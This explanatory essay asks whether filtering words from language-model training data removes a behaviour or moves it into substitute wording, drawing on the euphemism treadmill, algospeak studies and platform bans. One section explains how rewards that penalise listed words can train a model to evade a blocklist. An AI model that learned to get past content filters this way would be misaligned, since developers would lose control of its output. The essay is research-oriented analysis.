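# Does Filtering Words from Training Data Remove a Behaviour or Move It into Other Words?

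## What filtering can remove: words, knowledge and tendencies

One way to keep a language model from learning something is to delete the text it would learn it from. Developers call this data filtering, and they use it on abuse, adult content, instructions for making weapons and much other material they don't want a model to reproduce. The collections they filter are far too large for people to read. The easiest way to find unwanted text is by its words, but people can say almost anything in other words. Does filtering by words remove the knowledge or behaviour behind them, or does the model still express it through paraphrase and euphemism?

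Filtering words from training data can remove a behaviour or move it into other words. Precise technical knowledge seems easier to remove than a general disposition such as rudeness. Much also depends on how much of the surrounding text is deleted, because deleting only a word leaves many of the sentences that gave it its meaning. The result also depends on whether anything pushes the speaker or the model to find new wording. Penalising certain words in a finished model can do this, but deleting text before training does not.

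Suppose a developer does not want an assistant to encourage gambling, and so deletes training text that contains "gamble", "bet", "casino", "wager" or their inflected forms. The list omits "have a flutter", which is British English for placing a small bet, and "take a punt", which means much the same. The finished model never tells anyone to place a bet, but it still encourages gambling by suggesting they have a flutter on the morning of a big race.

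Counting listed words would make the filter look successful here. Only a meaning-level judge, a person or model that decides whether an answer encourages gambling in any wording, would notice the problem. "Place a bet" and "have a flutter" are different surface forms, meaning the particular words, phrases or spellings used to say something. "Have a flutter" is a substitute, a different surface form that serves the same purpose as the suppressed one. Relocation is a rise in the use of substitutes caused by suppressing the original wording. A single answer that suggests a flutter doesn't establish a rise, because the same model trained on unfiltered text might have suggested flutters just as often.

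### Training and filtering

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that token more likely.

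Post-training is all the training after that. Developers train the model on sample instructions with good answers, then on pairs of answers where a person or another model picked one over the other, and often on problems whose answers a program can check. These preferences and checks act as rewards, which make answers that score well more probable.

Filtering usually happens before pretraining. It can remove whole documents or, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes, single tokens. Engineers can find the unwanted text with a word list or a classifier. A word list, usually called a blocklist, is a set of strings whose presence marks a text for deletion. Looking up strings takes very little computation. A classifier is a model, usually trained on examples that people have labelled, that scores text for whether it belongs to an unwanted category.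 It takes more computation to run, but it can take account of the rest of the sentence.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* that word lists miss harmful pages that use no listed word and flag harmless pages that use one in an academic or explanatory way. The gambling list misses a tipster's column that recommends a "flutter", but deletes a clinic's advice to compulsive gamblers and any page where someone writes "I bet it will rain".

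Recall and precision measure these faults. Recall is the share of unwanted text that a filter catches, and precision is the share of what it catches that is unwanted. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million encourage gambling, and the word list marks 4,000 documents, 800 of them correctly. Recall is then 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, and precision is 800 out of 4,000, or 20%. Accuracy would be useless here, because a filter that deleted nothing would still classify 99.9% of the documents correctly. Jurafsky and Martin give a similar example in which 100 of a million tweets concern a pie company, and a classifier that finds none of them is 99.99% accurate.

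The 200 documents that got through are missed text, meaning text that expresses the unwanted thing but that the filter did not catch. Each of them encourages gambling without using a listed word, so the promotion that remains in the corpus is the part written in substitutes. Adding a classifier does not help if it only checks what the word list has flagged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind for text related to biological weapons, in which documents with two or more listed terms go on to a classifier and the rest stay in the corpus without further review. Such a classifier can raise precision by keeping harmless documents that the word list flagged, but it cannot raise recall, because text the list does not flag, such as the tipster's column, never reaches it.

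### Meaning from context

Better lists would not settle the matter, because a model doesn't learn each word separately. It infers what a word means from the words around it, and linguists described this kind of inference long before anyone built such models. Zellig Harris observed in 1954 that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. In a passage that Jurafsky and Martin quote, Harris wrote that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds "roughly to the amount of difference in their environments". Firth (1957) wrote the line that textbooks still repeat, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!", in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. Firth's example was "ass" as a term of abuse, which English speakers know from its habitual place after "you silly" and "don't be such an".

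The idea is now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it by asking the reader to imagine meeting the unfamiliar word "ongchoi" in sentences where it is sautéed with garlic, served over rice and praised for its leaves. Anyone who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences can correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green, without being given a definition or seeing "ongchoi" and "spinach" in the same sentence.

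Pretraining does something similar with numbers. The model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space. As training corrects the model's guesses, tokens that fit the same gaps tend to move closer together. "Bet", "wager" and "flutter" all fit near "odds", "bookmaker", "winnings" and "£10 on the favourite". If the developer removes only the listed words, the surrounding words stay in the corpus, and the model can still learn the meaning of "flutter" from them. If the developer deletes every document that contains a listed word, many of the surrounding words go too, but a racing report can give the odds on every runner without using the word "bet". A model could therefore learn what a flutter is without reading "bet".

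The ongchoi guess works only because the reader already knows about spinach. A filter that removed most writing about odds, stakes and bookmakers would leave little context from which to infer the betting sense of "flutter". Neither linguist thought that neighbouring words fully determine meaning. Firth warned against treating a word's habitual companions as its whole conceptual meaning, and Harris noted that "bumped into a pole" can describe either a minor accident or a chance meeting with a Polish person. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) discusses Harris's example in a close reading of both writers.

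Brunila and LaViolette also show that Harris and Firth disagreed about what counts as context. Harris meant the surrounding language, while Firth also included the situation, meaning who is speaking, what objects are present and what happens as a result. A child whose books never use the word "bet" will still see the betting shop on the high street. A model trained only on text learns about situations only where somebody has written them down, so in principle a developer could delete everything from which it might learn about gambling. But that would be a lot of text, and the model would lose much else with it.

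### Knowledge and tendencies

How much training data a developer has to filter out depends on what they are trying to remove. Knowledge here means precise facts or skills that a model needs in order to do something, such as the steps for building a bomb. According to the blog post that accompanies the O'Brien paper, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses a request. A tendency is a disposition to do something that takes little precise knowledge, such as insulting people. Research papers usually call it a propensity.

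O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works differently on knowledge and tendencies. They argue that precise scientific or engineering knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, so a filter that finds those documents can keep the model from learning it. Tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests don't require such precise knowledge. The evidence for this hypothesis comes later, with the attempts to filter out a tendency.

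Encouraging people to gamble is mostly a tendency, though some of what a tipster does takes knowledge. A model that has never read how a Yankee (a set of eleven bets on four selections) pays out will probably explain it wrongly. But urging somebody to bet their rent money on a horse takes only the general idea that people can stake money on a result, plus a habit of urging. Examples of urging appear throughout the corpus, in advertisements, sports columns and dares between friends. Most of them contain no gambling terms, so filtering out gambling words would not remove the habit.

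### Why unlisted wording appears

Suppose the filtered model tells a user to "have a flutter". The filter may have missed text that already used those words, the model may have worked out the idea from other text, or something in training may have rewarded the new wording. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they need different fixes.

The simplest explanation, and the first to check, is that the filter missed some text. The tipster's column stayed in the corpus, and the model learned to write like it. Deleting other passages can even make the missed wording more frequent. Imagine 100 passages that lead up to a suggestion for race day, of which 60 recommend a bet, 10 a flutter and 30 a picnic. A model that reproduced those proportions would suggest a flutter 10% of the time. If the 60 passages containing "bet" are deleted, flutters make up 10 of the remaining 40,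 or 25%. Encouragement to gamble has fallen from 70% of suggestions to 25%, but suggestions of a flutter have become two and a half times as common, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one.

This is relocation by the definition above, even though the process did not favour "flutter" for being off the list. The 15-point rise in unlisted wording is a quarter of the 60-point fall in listed wording. This ratio, called the relocated share here, comes up again with the tests for relocation.

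A model might also suggest a small bet even after a filter has removed every document that encourages gambling, however it is worded. The model would then be drawing on indirect evidence, which is remaining text from which it can work out something that was deleted. For example, a probability textbook explains odds, a business page reports what bookmakers earn, a restaurant critic recommends "taking a punt" on the tasting menu, and thousands of advertisements tell readers to act today. Together these texts contain the ingredients of a gambling advertisement, but no reasonable filter would delete them. Improving the filter's recall would not help, because it has already removed every document it was meant to remove.

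Reward works on the model's own answers, so it belongs to post-training. Suppose raters, human or automatic, prefer lively, enthusiastic suggestions for race day, and the developer also subtracts points whenever a listed word appears. The model produces two answers to the same request. One recommends a "bet" and loses points, while the other recommends a "flutter", is just as lively and loses none. Training makes the "flutter" answer more likely and the "bet" answer less likely, and over many such pairs the model shifts to encouraging phrases that aren't on the list. Such rewards are easy to set up. Jurafsky and Martin include the presence or absence of keywords among the constraints that a program can check automatically during training.

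Only this last process resembles evasion. It requires no intention from the model, but it selects wording that gets past the list, and it will do so again each time the developer adds a word. Deleting documents before pretraining has no comparable effect. In pretraining, the only correction a model receives comes from the token that actually followed in the text, so a deleted document neither penalises the model for "bet" nor rewards it for avoiding the word. The people who wrote the training text may have had a reason to evade a filter, if they were writing for a platform that removed posts about betting. Their rewordings then reach the model like any other text the developer's filter misses.

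A developer can therefore narrow down the cause without knowing how the model works internally. If the model already suggested flutters after pretraining, before any training with rewards, then reward did not create the habit, though it may since have strengthened it. The developer can then search the filtered corpus for "flutter" and "punt". Finding passages that encourage gambling in those words suggests that the filter missed some text. If there are none, the remaining possible causes are indirect evidence and phrases that nobody thought to search for.

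## Why replacement words take on the old meaning in human language

A euphemism is a milder substitute for a word that speakers find harsh or embarrassing. Many euphemisms eventually sound as bad as the words they replaced, because speakers keep using them for the same things and with the same attitude, and listeners learn to associate them with that attitude. When that happens, people often propose a new euphemism, which can go through the same change.

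Sharon Henderson Taylor, a linguist at the University of Oregon, called this the "euphemism cycle" in a 1974 article on English terms for low intelligence. The term now in common use, "euphemism treadmill", comes from *The Game of the Name* (Pinker, 1994), an essay about a *Los Angeles Times* style guide that banned or restricted some 150 words and phrases. In one of its examples, "water closet" gave way to "toilet" (once a word for any care of the body, as in "toilet kit"), then to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". Pinker concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge", meaning that a new name takes on the associations of the concept and does not improve them. He would take it as a sign of equal and respectful attitudes to minorities if the names for them stopped changing.

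The observation predates both labels. In 1905, the linguist Otto Jespersen described how euphemisms take on the meanings of the words they replace. *Names and Things* (1916), an unsigned article in the medical weekly *The Hospital*, traced the replacement of "madness" by "lunacy", "insanity", "unsoundness of mind" and then "nervous breakdown", which it predicted would last only a few years. Reformers at the time wanted to rename lunatic asylums "mental hospitals". The article pointed out that "asylum", a word for a refuge, had replaced "madhouse", and predicted that the new name would also take on the old meaning.

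A mild literal meaning does little to stop a word from becoming an insult. "Lunacy" once meant only that the moon governed a person. Pinker's explanation is that people memorise words as arbitrary labels and forget how they were built, which is why hardly anyone thinks of breaking a fast at breakfast. People learn a word by hearing others use it, so Firth's point that a word is known by the company it keeps applies to how people feel about the word as well as to what it refers to. A child who hears "special" mostly in taunts learns it as a taunt, whatever the adults who chose it intended.

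### Terms for intellectual disability

"Idiot" first meant a private person, according to *It Befalls Words to Fall Down* (Borkowska and Kleparski, 2007), a survey of words whose meanings worsened. *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill* (Stollznow, 2020) dates "idiot" to the fourteenth century and "imbecile" to the sixteenth, and describes "moron" as a newer term that replaced "simpleton" and "feebleminded". Doctors used all three words in a classification of intelligence that they have since abandoned. People who have never heard of the classification still use the words as insults.

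One American professional body has changed its name repeatedly as words for intellectual disability became insults. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves*, doctors founded it in 1876 as the Association of Medical Officers of American Institutions for Idiotic and Feebleminded Persons. They thought "idiotic" and "feebleminded" were compassionate terms, but both became playground taunts, and the association had dropped them by 1933. Two name changes later, in 2007, it became the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities.

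"Mentally handicapped" was a standard term until it took on negative connotations in the 1960s. In the middle of the century, doctors also introduced "mental retardation" for people with an IQ below 70 and limited social and practical skills. Stollznow writes that this term became negative almost immediately, but official usage took longer to change. In 1974, the US Postal Service issued a stamp captioned "Retarded Children Can be Helped". LH (2012), in *Non-negative 1974 connotation of the word retarded*, a reply on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, compares the word to "developing" in "developing country", since both imply future improvement. The next term, "special", was chosen to sound positive but also took on negative connotations, though it remains acceptable in names such as the Special Olympics. The US Social Security Administration adopted "intellectual disability" in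 2013.

The older words stayed in use as new ones arrived. "Retardation" was still part of the registered name of the gene behind fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition, when seventeen national patient associations agreed in November 2021 to work towards removing the word. *The Use of "Retardation" in FRAXA, FMRP, FMR1 and Other Designations* sets out their case. So the same word can be a slur in a playground and a routine label in a genetics paper at the same time.

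### How a word sours

Taboo can remove a word from use even when nobody objects to its meaning. *Euphemism and Language Change* (Burridge, 2012) describes a custom on Santa Cruz, in the Solomon Islands, where people must not say the names of certain in-laws. These names usually contain ordinary words, so a man whose mother-in-law is called Ikio, from *kio* ("bird"), has to find another way to talk about birds.

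Euphemisms usually take on the old meaning through contamination, in which the topic's unpleasant associations attach to the new word and the next generation learns it as the direct term. Burridge and the linguist Keith Allan sum this up in the rule that bad connotations drive out good. "Senile" was not yet an insult in the phrase "a senile maturity of judgment", which appears in Samuel Johnson's dictionary. "Geriatric" began in the 1920s as a neutral medical adjective and was contemptuous in everyday speech by the 1960s, although doctors still use it neutrally. The rule also fits psychological work from the 1950s, in which Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words and phrases on scales from good to bad, strong to weak and active to passive. An unfavourable element tended to dominate how people interpreted the words around it.

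Burridge also describes a second process, in which a phrase loses its novelty. "Golden ager" and "dynamic maturity" fell out of use before people came to resent them. Most slang also falls out of use, and in one study of American students, fewer than 10% of the slang expressions survived fifteen years. So rapid turnover in words for old age doesn't by itself show that stigma drove each change.

Neither process explains why speakers coin the next term when they do. In *Changes In Expressive Meaning*, Schaden proposes an explanation based on a computer simulation. According to Schaden, only O'Neill's 2011 critique of politically correct language had already offered a precise mechanism. Each simulated speaker has an attitude to some group of people, from −1 (very hostile) to 1 (very warm). Social pressure makes all speakers want to sound warmer than they are, but only within a credible distance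 of their real attitude.

Suppose a speaker whose attitude is 0.1 uses a word that has signalled 0.3. Once enough people do this, listeners take the word to signal 0.1. A speaker at 0.3 then needs a warmer word, and in the simulation the most favourable group eventually introduces one. Meanwhile, the older, plain term starts to sound hostile, because anyone who wanted to seem well disposed would have avoided it.

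Schaden's simulation produced the cycle whether attitudes stayed fixed or drifted towards the warmth that people were signalling. This is a problem for Pinker's test, because names could keep changing while attitudes improved, as long as people still competed to sound kind. The simulation shows that such competition is enough to produce a treadmill, but not how much of the history of "senile" or "retarded" it explains.

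### Euphemisms that last

Some euphemisms have remained largely inoffensive for centuries. Burridge notes that English speakers have used "sleep with" for sex since the tenth century, "pass away" since the fourteenth and "elderly" since the early 1600s. McGlone, Beck and Pfiester (2006) took such survivals as evidence against contamination, reasoning that if a euphemism's topic taints it, the most familiar euphemisms should sound the worst. They proposed a rival account, camouflage, in which a stock phrase goes unnoticed because people process it without thinking, whereas an unusual one makes them wonder why the speaker is being so delicate.

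Two studies supported the camouflage account, which holds that familiar euphemisms are polite because they draw little attention to their topic. In the first, the more familiar people rated a euphemism, the more polite they rated it. For example, they rated "pass away" as more polite than "jump the last hurdle". In the second, people read a story in which a character urinates, described either bluntly or with a more or less conventional euphemism, and the study tested how the wording affected their response to the event. Recall of the event differed with the wording, and when the story used "urinate", 87% of readers later listed it among the events they remembered.

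Burridge objects that a phrase has to survive before it can become familiar, so asking whether today's familiar euphemisms are polite tends to miss those that lost their politeness and fell out of use. Burridge adds that people rarely use many of the familiar phrases on the researchers' list, such as "heed nature's call", in everyday language, and that the ones they do use are vague. "Pass away" barely hints at death, and "elderly" only means somewhat old. But Burridge concedes that it remains a mystery why some euphemisms last so long.

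The two sides also disagree about why the words for toilets changed. McGlone and colleagues attribute the change from "water closet" to "bathroom" to changes in the fixture itself. Burridge replies that things rarely lose their names because of new technology. Cars still have dashboards, though the original was a board that kept mud off a coach driver, and people still write with pens, a word that once meant "feather". Burridge's argument is stronger on this point. However, the experiments show that frequent use alone is not enough to spoil a euphemism, which a history of words that acquired bad connotations cannot show.

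### Whether a new label changes attitudes

Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016), in *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism*, directly tested the treadmill's most recent terms. They asked 530 American adults to imagine choosing, for example, a college roommate or a partner for a work project, and to rank four candidates. One candidate's description sometimes included "has special needs", "has a disability" or a particular condition such as "is blind". Each participant saw only three such labels among 24 candidates, which helped hide the study's purpose.

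Participants ranked the candidate last out of four in 26.6% of cases when there was no label, close to the 25% expected by chance. The figure rose to 33.4% with "a disability", 34.7% with a named disability and 40.4% with "special needs". The euphemism therefore led to more last-place rankings than the blunt word it was meant to soften. Among participants with a personal connection to disability, such as a disabled relative, it did no better or worse than the blunt word.

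The result is consistent with a euphemism that has taken on negative associations, but the experiment has no measurement from when "special needs" was new. The study's own data also point to another possible explanation. When participants wrote down what each term brought to mind, "special needs" more often evoked intellectual disability, autism and similar conditions, while "disability" more often evoked physical and sensory ones. Some participants may therefore have been rejecting a roommate they imagined as having a different kind of condition.

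Other relabelling seems to have little effect. *What should we call mental ill health?* reviews experiments that compared labels such as "mental illness", "mental disorder" and "mental health problem". Szeto, Luong and Dobson found no difference in students' attitudes or in how much distance they wanted from the person described. Fox and colleagues found no difference on several measures of stigma. Lawson, however, found that people wanted more distance from someone described as having a "mental disorder".

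Experiments show, though, that a new word can soften people's reactions, so those reactions don't depend on the concept alone. In *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* (Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce, 2011), participants read words aloud while electrodes on their skin recorded their arousal, and swear words produced a larger response than euphemisms for the same things. *Euphemistic language can sway opinions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports four studies in which people judged actions more favourably under a milder description, such as "neutralizing" instead of "killing". The treadmill is a claim about what happens to words over decades, and none of these experiments followed a label for that long.

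### How far the treadmill rests on chosen examples

Most of the evidence for the cycle comes from words that writers picked because their meanings had worsened. In Burridge's account of smell words, for example, older words consistently name fouler smells, but the account covers only a handful of words. "Stench", first recorded in 893, is the foulest, while "aroma", from the 1800s, is among the sweetest.

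In *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words*, Vejdemo and Hörberg (2016) asked what predicts how often Indo-European languages have replaced the word for a given meaning. They studied 167 basic meanings, such as "stone" and "tongue", from a list that was not compiled to study euphemism. The languages in their data have 46 unrelated families of words for "dirty" and only 4 for "tongue". To approximate how readily a meaning attracts euphemisms, they used ratings of how much emotion the English word arouses. Number of synonyms was the strongest predictor of replacement, and frequency, imageability and number of senses also predicted it. Emotional arousal is not among the significant predictors they report.

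This is evidence against the treadmill as a general law of vocabulary, but weaker evidence against it as an account of stigmatised topics, because a list of basic meanings includes few of them. Euphemisms also create synonyms, so the synonym count could include part of their effect. Taboo can also change a word's sounds instead of replacing the word. Burridge cites the historical linguist Hans Henrich Hock, who blames taboo for the sound changes in "tongue", a word that looks very stable in these figures. The changes were so irregular across the Indo-European languages that linguists cannot reconstruct the original form.

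Many words have also improved in meaning. "Knight" once meant a boy and "minister" a servant, as Borkowska and Kleparski note, and Grammarphobia's *On the euphemism treadmill* adds that "nice" meant foolish and "shrewd" wicked. Most of these words were never euphemisms, so they don't contradict the cycle, but they show that words have no built-in tendency to worsen. Borkowska and Kleparski also report that words for women have worsened far more often than they have improved, while words for men have tended to do the opposite. That difference is hard to explain by repeated use, but is what one would expect if attitudes to the people named caused the changes.

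Speakers can go back to a word they had abandoned. *Who you are or what you have* tracked the use of identity-first wording, which puts the condition before the person ("autistic person"), and person-first wording ("person with autism"). In English-language books, the identity-first forms declined across many conditions from 1980 onwards, but in recent decades the decline has slowed or begun to reverse. A taboo can also end. *The Hospital* observed in 1916 that people had once called the devil "Old Nick" or "the Old Gentleman" out of fear, and used the proper name without hesitation once they stopped being afraid.

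### What carries over to a filtered corpus

A language model learns attitudes as well as meanings from text, even where no stigmatised word appears. Hauser and Schwarz (2023) review findings that, in ordinary text, African-American names occur with negative words more often than European-American names do. If hostile writers have moved from one term to another, a model trained on their writing can learn the hostility from either term.

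The remaining steps of the treadmill depend on speakers who keep the same attitude and go on talking. They notice that a word has become unacceptable and switch to another, until that word also reveals their attitude. Deleting documents from a corpus does not start this process, because people wrote the remaining text before the deletion and did not choose their words in response to it. The linguistics therefore gives no reason to expect that deleting "retard" will make a model coin a new insult, or make "special" more insulting than the text already made it.

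Filtering words is difficult because speakers have already adopted replacements by the time the filter runs. Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, counted 106 pairs of euphemisms and the terms they replace in newspaper articles, Reddit posts and parliamentary speeches. Some expressions were a euphemism in one pair and the term to avoid in another, such as "illegal immigrant", which replaces "illegal alien" and is itself replaced by "undocumented immigrant". A large corpus contains all these stages at once, with the insults, clinical reports and campaign leaflets from each.

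Suppose a developer wants a model that does not mock people with intellectual disabilities, and deletes every document containing "idiot", "moron" or "retard", including longer words built on them. The filter removes much of the mockery, but it also removes histories of medicine and papers on the fragile X gene, and it leaves in playground taunts that use "special". A model that repeats those taunts learned them from the remaining text, where people were already using "special" as a substitute. Adding "special" to the list would remove the taunts, but it would also remove documents that mention special offers or special relativity.

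The comparison with human speakers is closer when a developer filters new text every year. Each new collection contains what people have written since the last one, and they may have changed their words to be polite or to get a post past a moderator. A word list that caught most of the mockery in one collection can miss much of it in the next, even though the filter did not cause the change in wording.

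## How people reword what platforms ban, and what reaches training data

Social media platforms also use word lists to find unwanted posts, but someone whose post disappears can write another one in words that aren't on the list. Researchers call this rewording "algospeak". Unlike an ordinary euphemism, which spares a listener's feelings, algospeak is meant to be understood by people but not by software. Much of it stays on the web, where developers collect text to train language models.

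### Restricted hashtags on Instagram

In April 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. It removed some from its search results and put warnings on others, though users could still post all of them. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) tracked 17 of these tags across 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

Users mostly stopped using the banned tags and switched to close variants, such as "thygap" for "thighgap". Each tag acquired about 40 variants on average, and the variants grew more complex over time. BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat* reports that posts with the variants had 15% more comments and 30% more likes than posts with the original tags. The posts with variants also focused more on loneliness and self-harm.

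When people swap a banned tag for a misspelling, the behaviour has clearly moved into other words, because few people would misspell a tag on purpose while the correct spelling still worked. But some of the variants may have had nothing to do with the restrictions. The 99 variants of "anorexia" include "anorexic" and the French "anorexique", which people would have used anyway.

Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, went further in its announcement, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, and blamed users' response to the ban for increasing participation by as much as 30%. The data cannot establish that, because Instagram restricted the tags for everyone at once, which left no similar group of unrestricted users for comparison. Instagram was also growing fast, from 1 million users to 15 million in 2011 alone, and a larger audience leaves more likes and comments. The people who learned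 a misspelled tag were also probably the most committed members of the community, and they might have drawn more responses under any tag. That would also explain why their posts were more distressed.

Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that the ban could have raised engagement because a search now brought up dozens of uncensored variants, giving people more to look at. This is plausible, but BuzzFeed News reported that the researchers did not go as far as attributing the rise to Instagram's policy. Likes and comments also measure how readers responded, not how often people promoted eating disorders. To work out the relocated share, the researchers would have needed counts of posts with each kind of tag, and an estimate of what those counts would have been without the restrictions.

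Some users later stopped using textual clues. Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes people who avoid hashtags and any other wording that would link their posts to the topic, and convey the message through the picture alone. No word list will find such posts, so a model trained on images can still learn from them, though a model trained only on text learns little.

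### How far wording can drift

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes a trade-off between escaping detection and being understood when people reword a message, for example by misspelling a hashtag. Let *d* be the amount of rewording, *U(d)* the share of readers who still understand the message, and *D(d)* the chance that a filter flags it. The writer wants to maximise *U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*). This product is small at both extremes, because the filter catches plain wording and hardly anyone understands very heavy rewording.

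To measure the two curves, the researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19. They reworded each one in seven ways, including paraphrase, abbreviation and code words, and at five strengths that changed between roughly 10% and 50% of the words, which produced 700 items. They then asked seven language models to judge whether each statement was misinformation and, in a separate test, to work out the original words.

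GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified half of the statements as harmless once they contained about 2.7 code words or 4.4 paraphrased words. (An appendix gives 3.7 code words for this model, and between 1.7 and 2.7 for the other six.) But correct reconstruction fell to 40% with a single code word. It took far fewer code words to hide the meaning from the model than to stop it flagging the statements, perhaps because the rest of each sentence still looked suspicious. The model could usually reconstruct familiar misspellings, and it still flagged more than 80% of the misspelled statements at the heaviest level of change.

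A substitute for a banned word has to stay understandable, which limits how much people can change the wording. A close group with its own slang can change it more than someone writing for the general public, because its members already know the slang. Popular substitutes have to be widely understood, so a language model can probably learn them easily from context.

However, the readers in this experiment were all models, and Fillies and colleagues counted a reconstruction as correct only if it closely matched the original word. A reader who took "have a flutter" to mean "gamble" would have failed if the original word was "bet", despite understanding the sentence. The test therefore underestimates how well readers understand paraphrases in particular, and people may understand wording that is further from the original than these figures suggest. The seven models are also no longer among the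 strongest available, and newer ones may be better at both tasks.

### Disguised wording in videos and game chat

Most harmful material on two Chinese video platforms seems to need no disguised wording. For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set up accounts that imitated teenagers on Douyin and Kwai and collected 186,727 videos over six months. Their classifier marked 6.11% of the videos as potentially harmful to teenagers. Of those, 11% used innocent-sounding terms for what they showed, and 23% added visual or other noise to confuse automatic detection.

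The true share of disguised wording could be higher, because the best-disguised videos may have escaped both the researchers' classifier and the platforms' filters. But uploaders had little reason to disguise harmful videos, since up to 96% of them were still available a month later.

People who keep running into a filter have more reason to change their wording. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about 2 million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Roblox's filter had blanked out parts of 88,273 of them, or about 4%. Grooming, harassment and threats still got through, sometimes because the intent was clear only from the whole conversation.

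Kaushik and Hasan then looked at 94 users whose messages the filter had already caught. These users reworded later messages and refined their methods as they learned what the filter would let through. The researchers chose them because they expected to find evasion, so the sample cannot show how common evasion is. Unlike a count of hashtags, though, it shows particular people changing their wording after the filter stopped them.

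### How well software recognises implied abuse

Zhou and colleagues' classifier uses a video's images, speech and text. In a test set where half the videos were harmful, it classified 94% of videos correctly and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones. Most videos in a real feed are harmless, so if it wrongly flagged the same share of them there, more than half of the videos it flagged would be false alarms. The rate in a real feed may be lower, because the harmless videos in the test set may have been harder to judge than typical ones.

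Finding new coded terms is harder than recognising familiar kinds of abuse. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested methods for finding dog whistles, which are phrases that sound innocent to most people but convey a hostile message to those who know the code. They gave each method a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and scored how well it found the rest. The score, out of 100, combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision.

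One common method looks for words whose embeddings are close to those of known terms. It scored 5.9 on Reddit posts, 2.5 on tweets and 1.9 on posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right. The researchers' own system, which finds posts similar to known examples and can pass them to a language model, improved on earlier methods by 2 to 20 points. They used small language models from 2023 and 2024, so a newer one might do better. The scores also measure how well a method discovers new terms, and a classifier might recognise an abusive post without being able to name the coded term in it.

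People disagree about what counts as a euphemism, which makes it hard to produce reliable examples for training a classifier. Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, collected sentences from American web pages that contained phrases such as "between jobs". They asked graduate students to label 500 of the sentences as euphemistic or literal. Pairs of labellers agreed on about 72% of them. This agreement scored 0.415 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

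They also tested how much a classifier's score depends on wording. When they replaced each euphemism with its plain meaning, the score for offensiveness rose by 30% on average. Many of the euphemisms were polite ones, such as "low-income" for "poor", so their lower score was often a fair judgement of tone. But a filter that deleted every sentence above a fixed score would remove some sentences in their plain wording and keep euphemistic versions with the same meaning.

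### Bans that reduced the behaviour

Platforms can also close the places where people gather, which seems to work better than restricting their words. In 2015, Reddit closed two hate forums, one that mocked fat people and one that attacked Black Americans, but left their members' accounts open. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared about 25,000 of these members with similar users who had not posted in either forum, by counting how often each group used words typical of the two forums.

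Relative to the comparison group, members of the fat-mocking forum who stayed on Reddit cut their use of clearly hateful words by 91%, and members of the racist forum cut theirs by 81%. Use of such words did not rise significantly in the forums they moved to. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that established norms and moderators there may have restrained the newcomers. Reddit also closed copies of the banned forums before they could grow.

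Counting words cannot rule out rewording, though. The researchers built their lists from posts written before the bans, so the lists could not include terms that members coined afterwards. They also tracked broader lists, which included words such as "BMI" and "IQ" that often appeared in the forums' arguments. Use of the words on these lists fell less, by 82% and 59%. Some members may have dropped the slurs but kept making the arguments, or they may have been using the words in ordinary conversation.

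Closing the forums also caused part of the fall directly, because members' totals before the ban included hateful posts in those forums, where no one could post afterwards. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) examines a larger ban, which closed about 2,000 forums in June 2020, and avoids this problem by counting only comments in forums that stayed open. Former members of the closed forums used about 20% fewer slurs in the open forums, even relative to other people in the same discussions.

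Di Lizia and Shevchenko also relied on a list of slurs, which they concede misses hateful statements made in other words. However, they found no sign that the members regrouped elsewhere on Reddit. Members replied to one another more often in the week after the ban, but the increase did not last. People scattered across thousands of forums would have had trouble keeping a code going, because a code needs readers who know it.

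In Zhou and colleagues' data from Douyin and Kwai, a crackdown in 2025 cut the share of harmful videos by more than 75%. They identified harmful videos with a classifier that uses images and speech as well as written text, rather than with a word list, so changed captions are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

Some people leave a platform instead of changing their behaviour. After the 2015 bans, 21% of the fat-mocking forum's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of similar users. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of the members' usernames on Voat, a rival site where people had set up a replacement for the forum.

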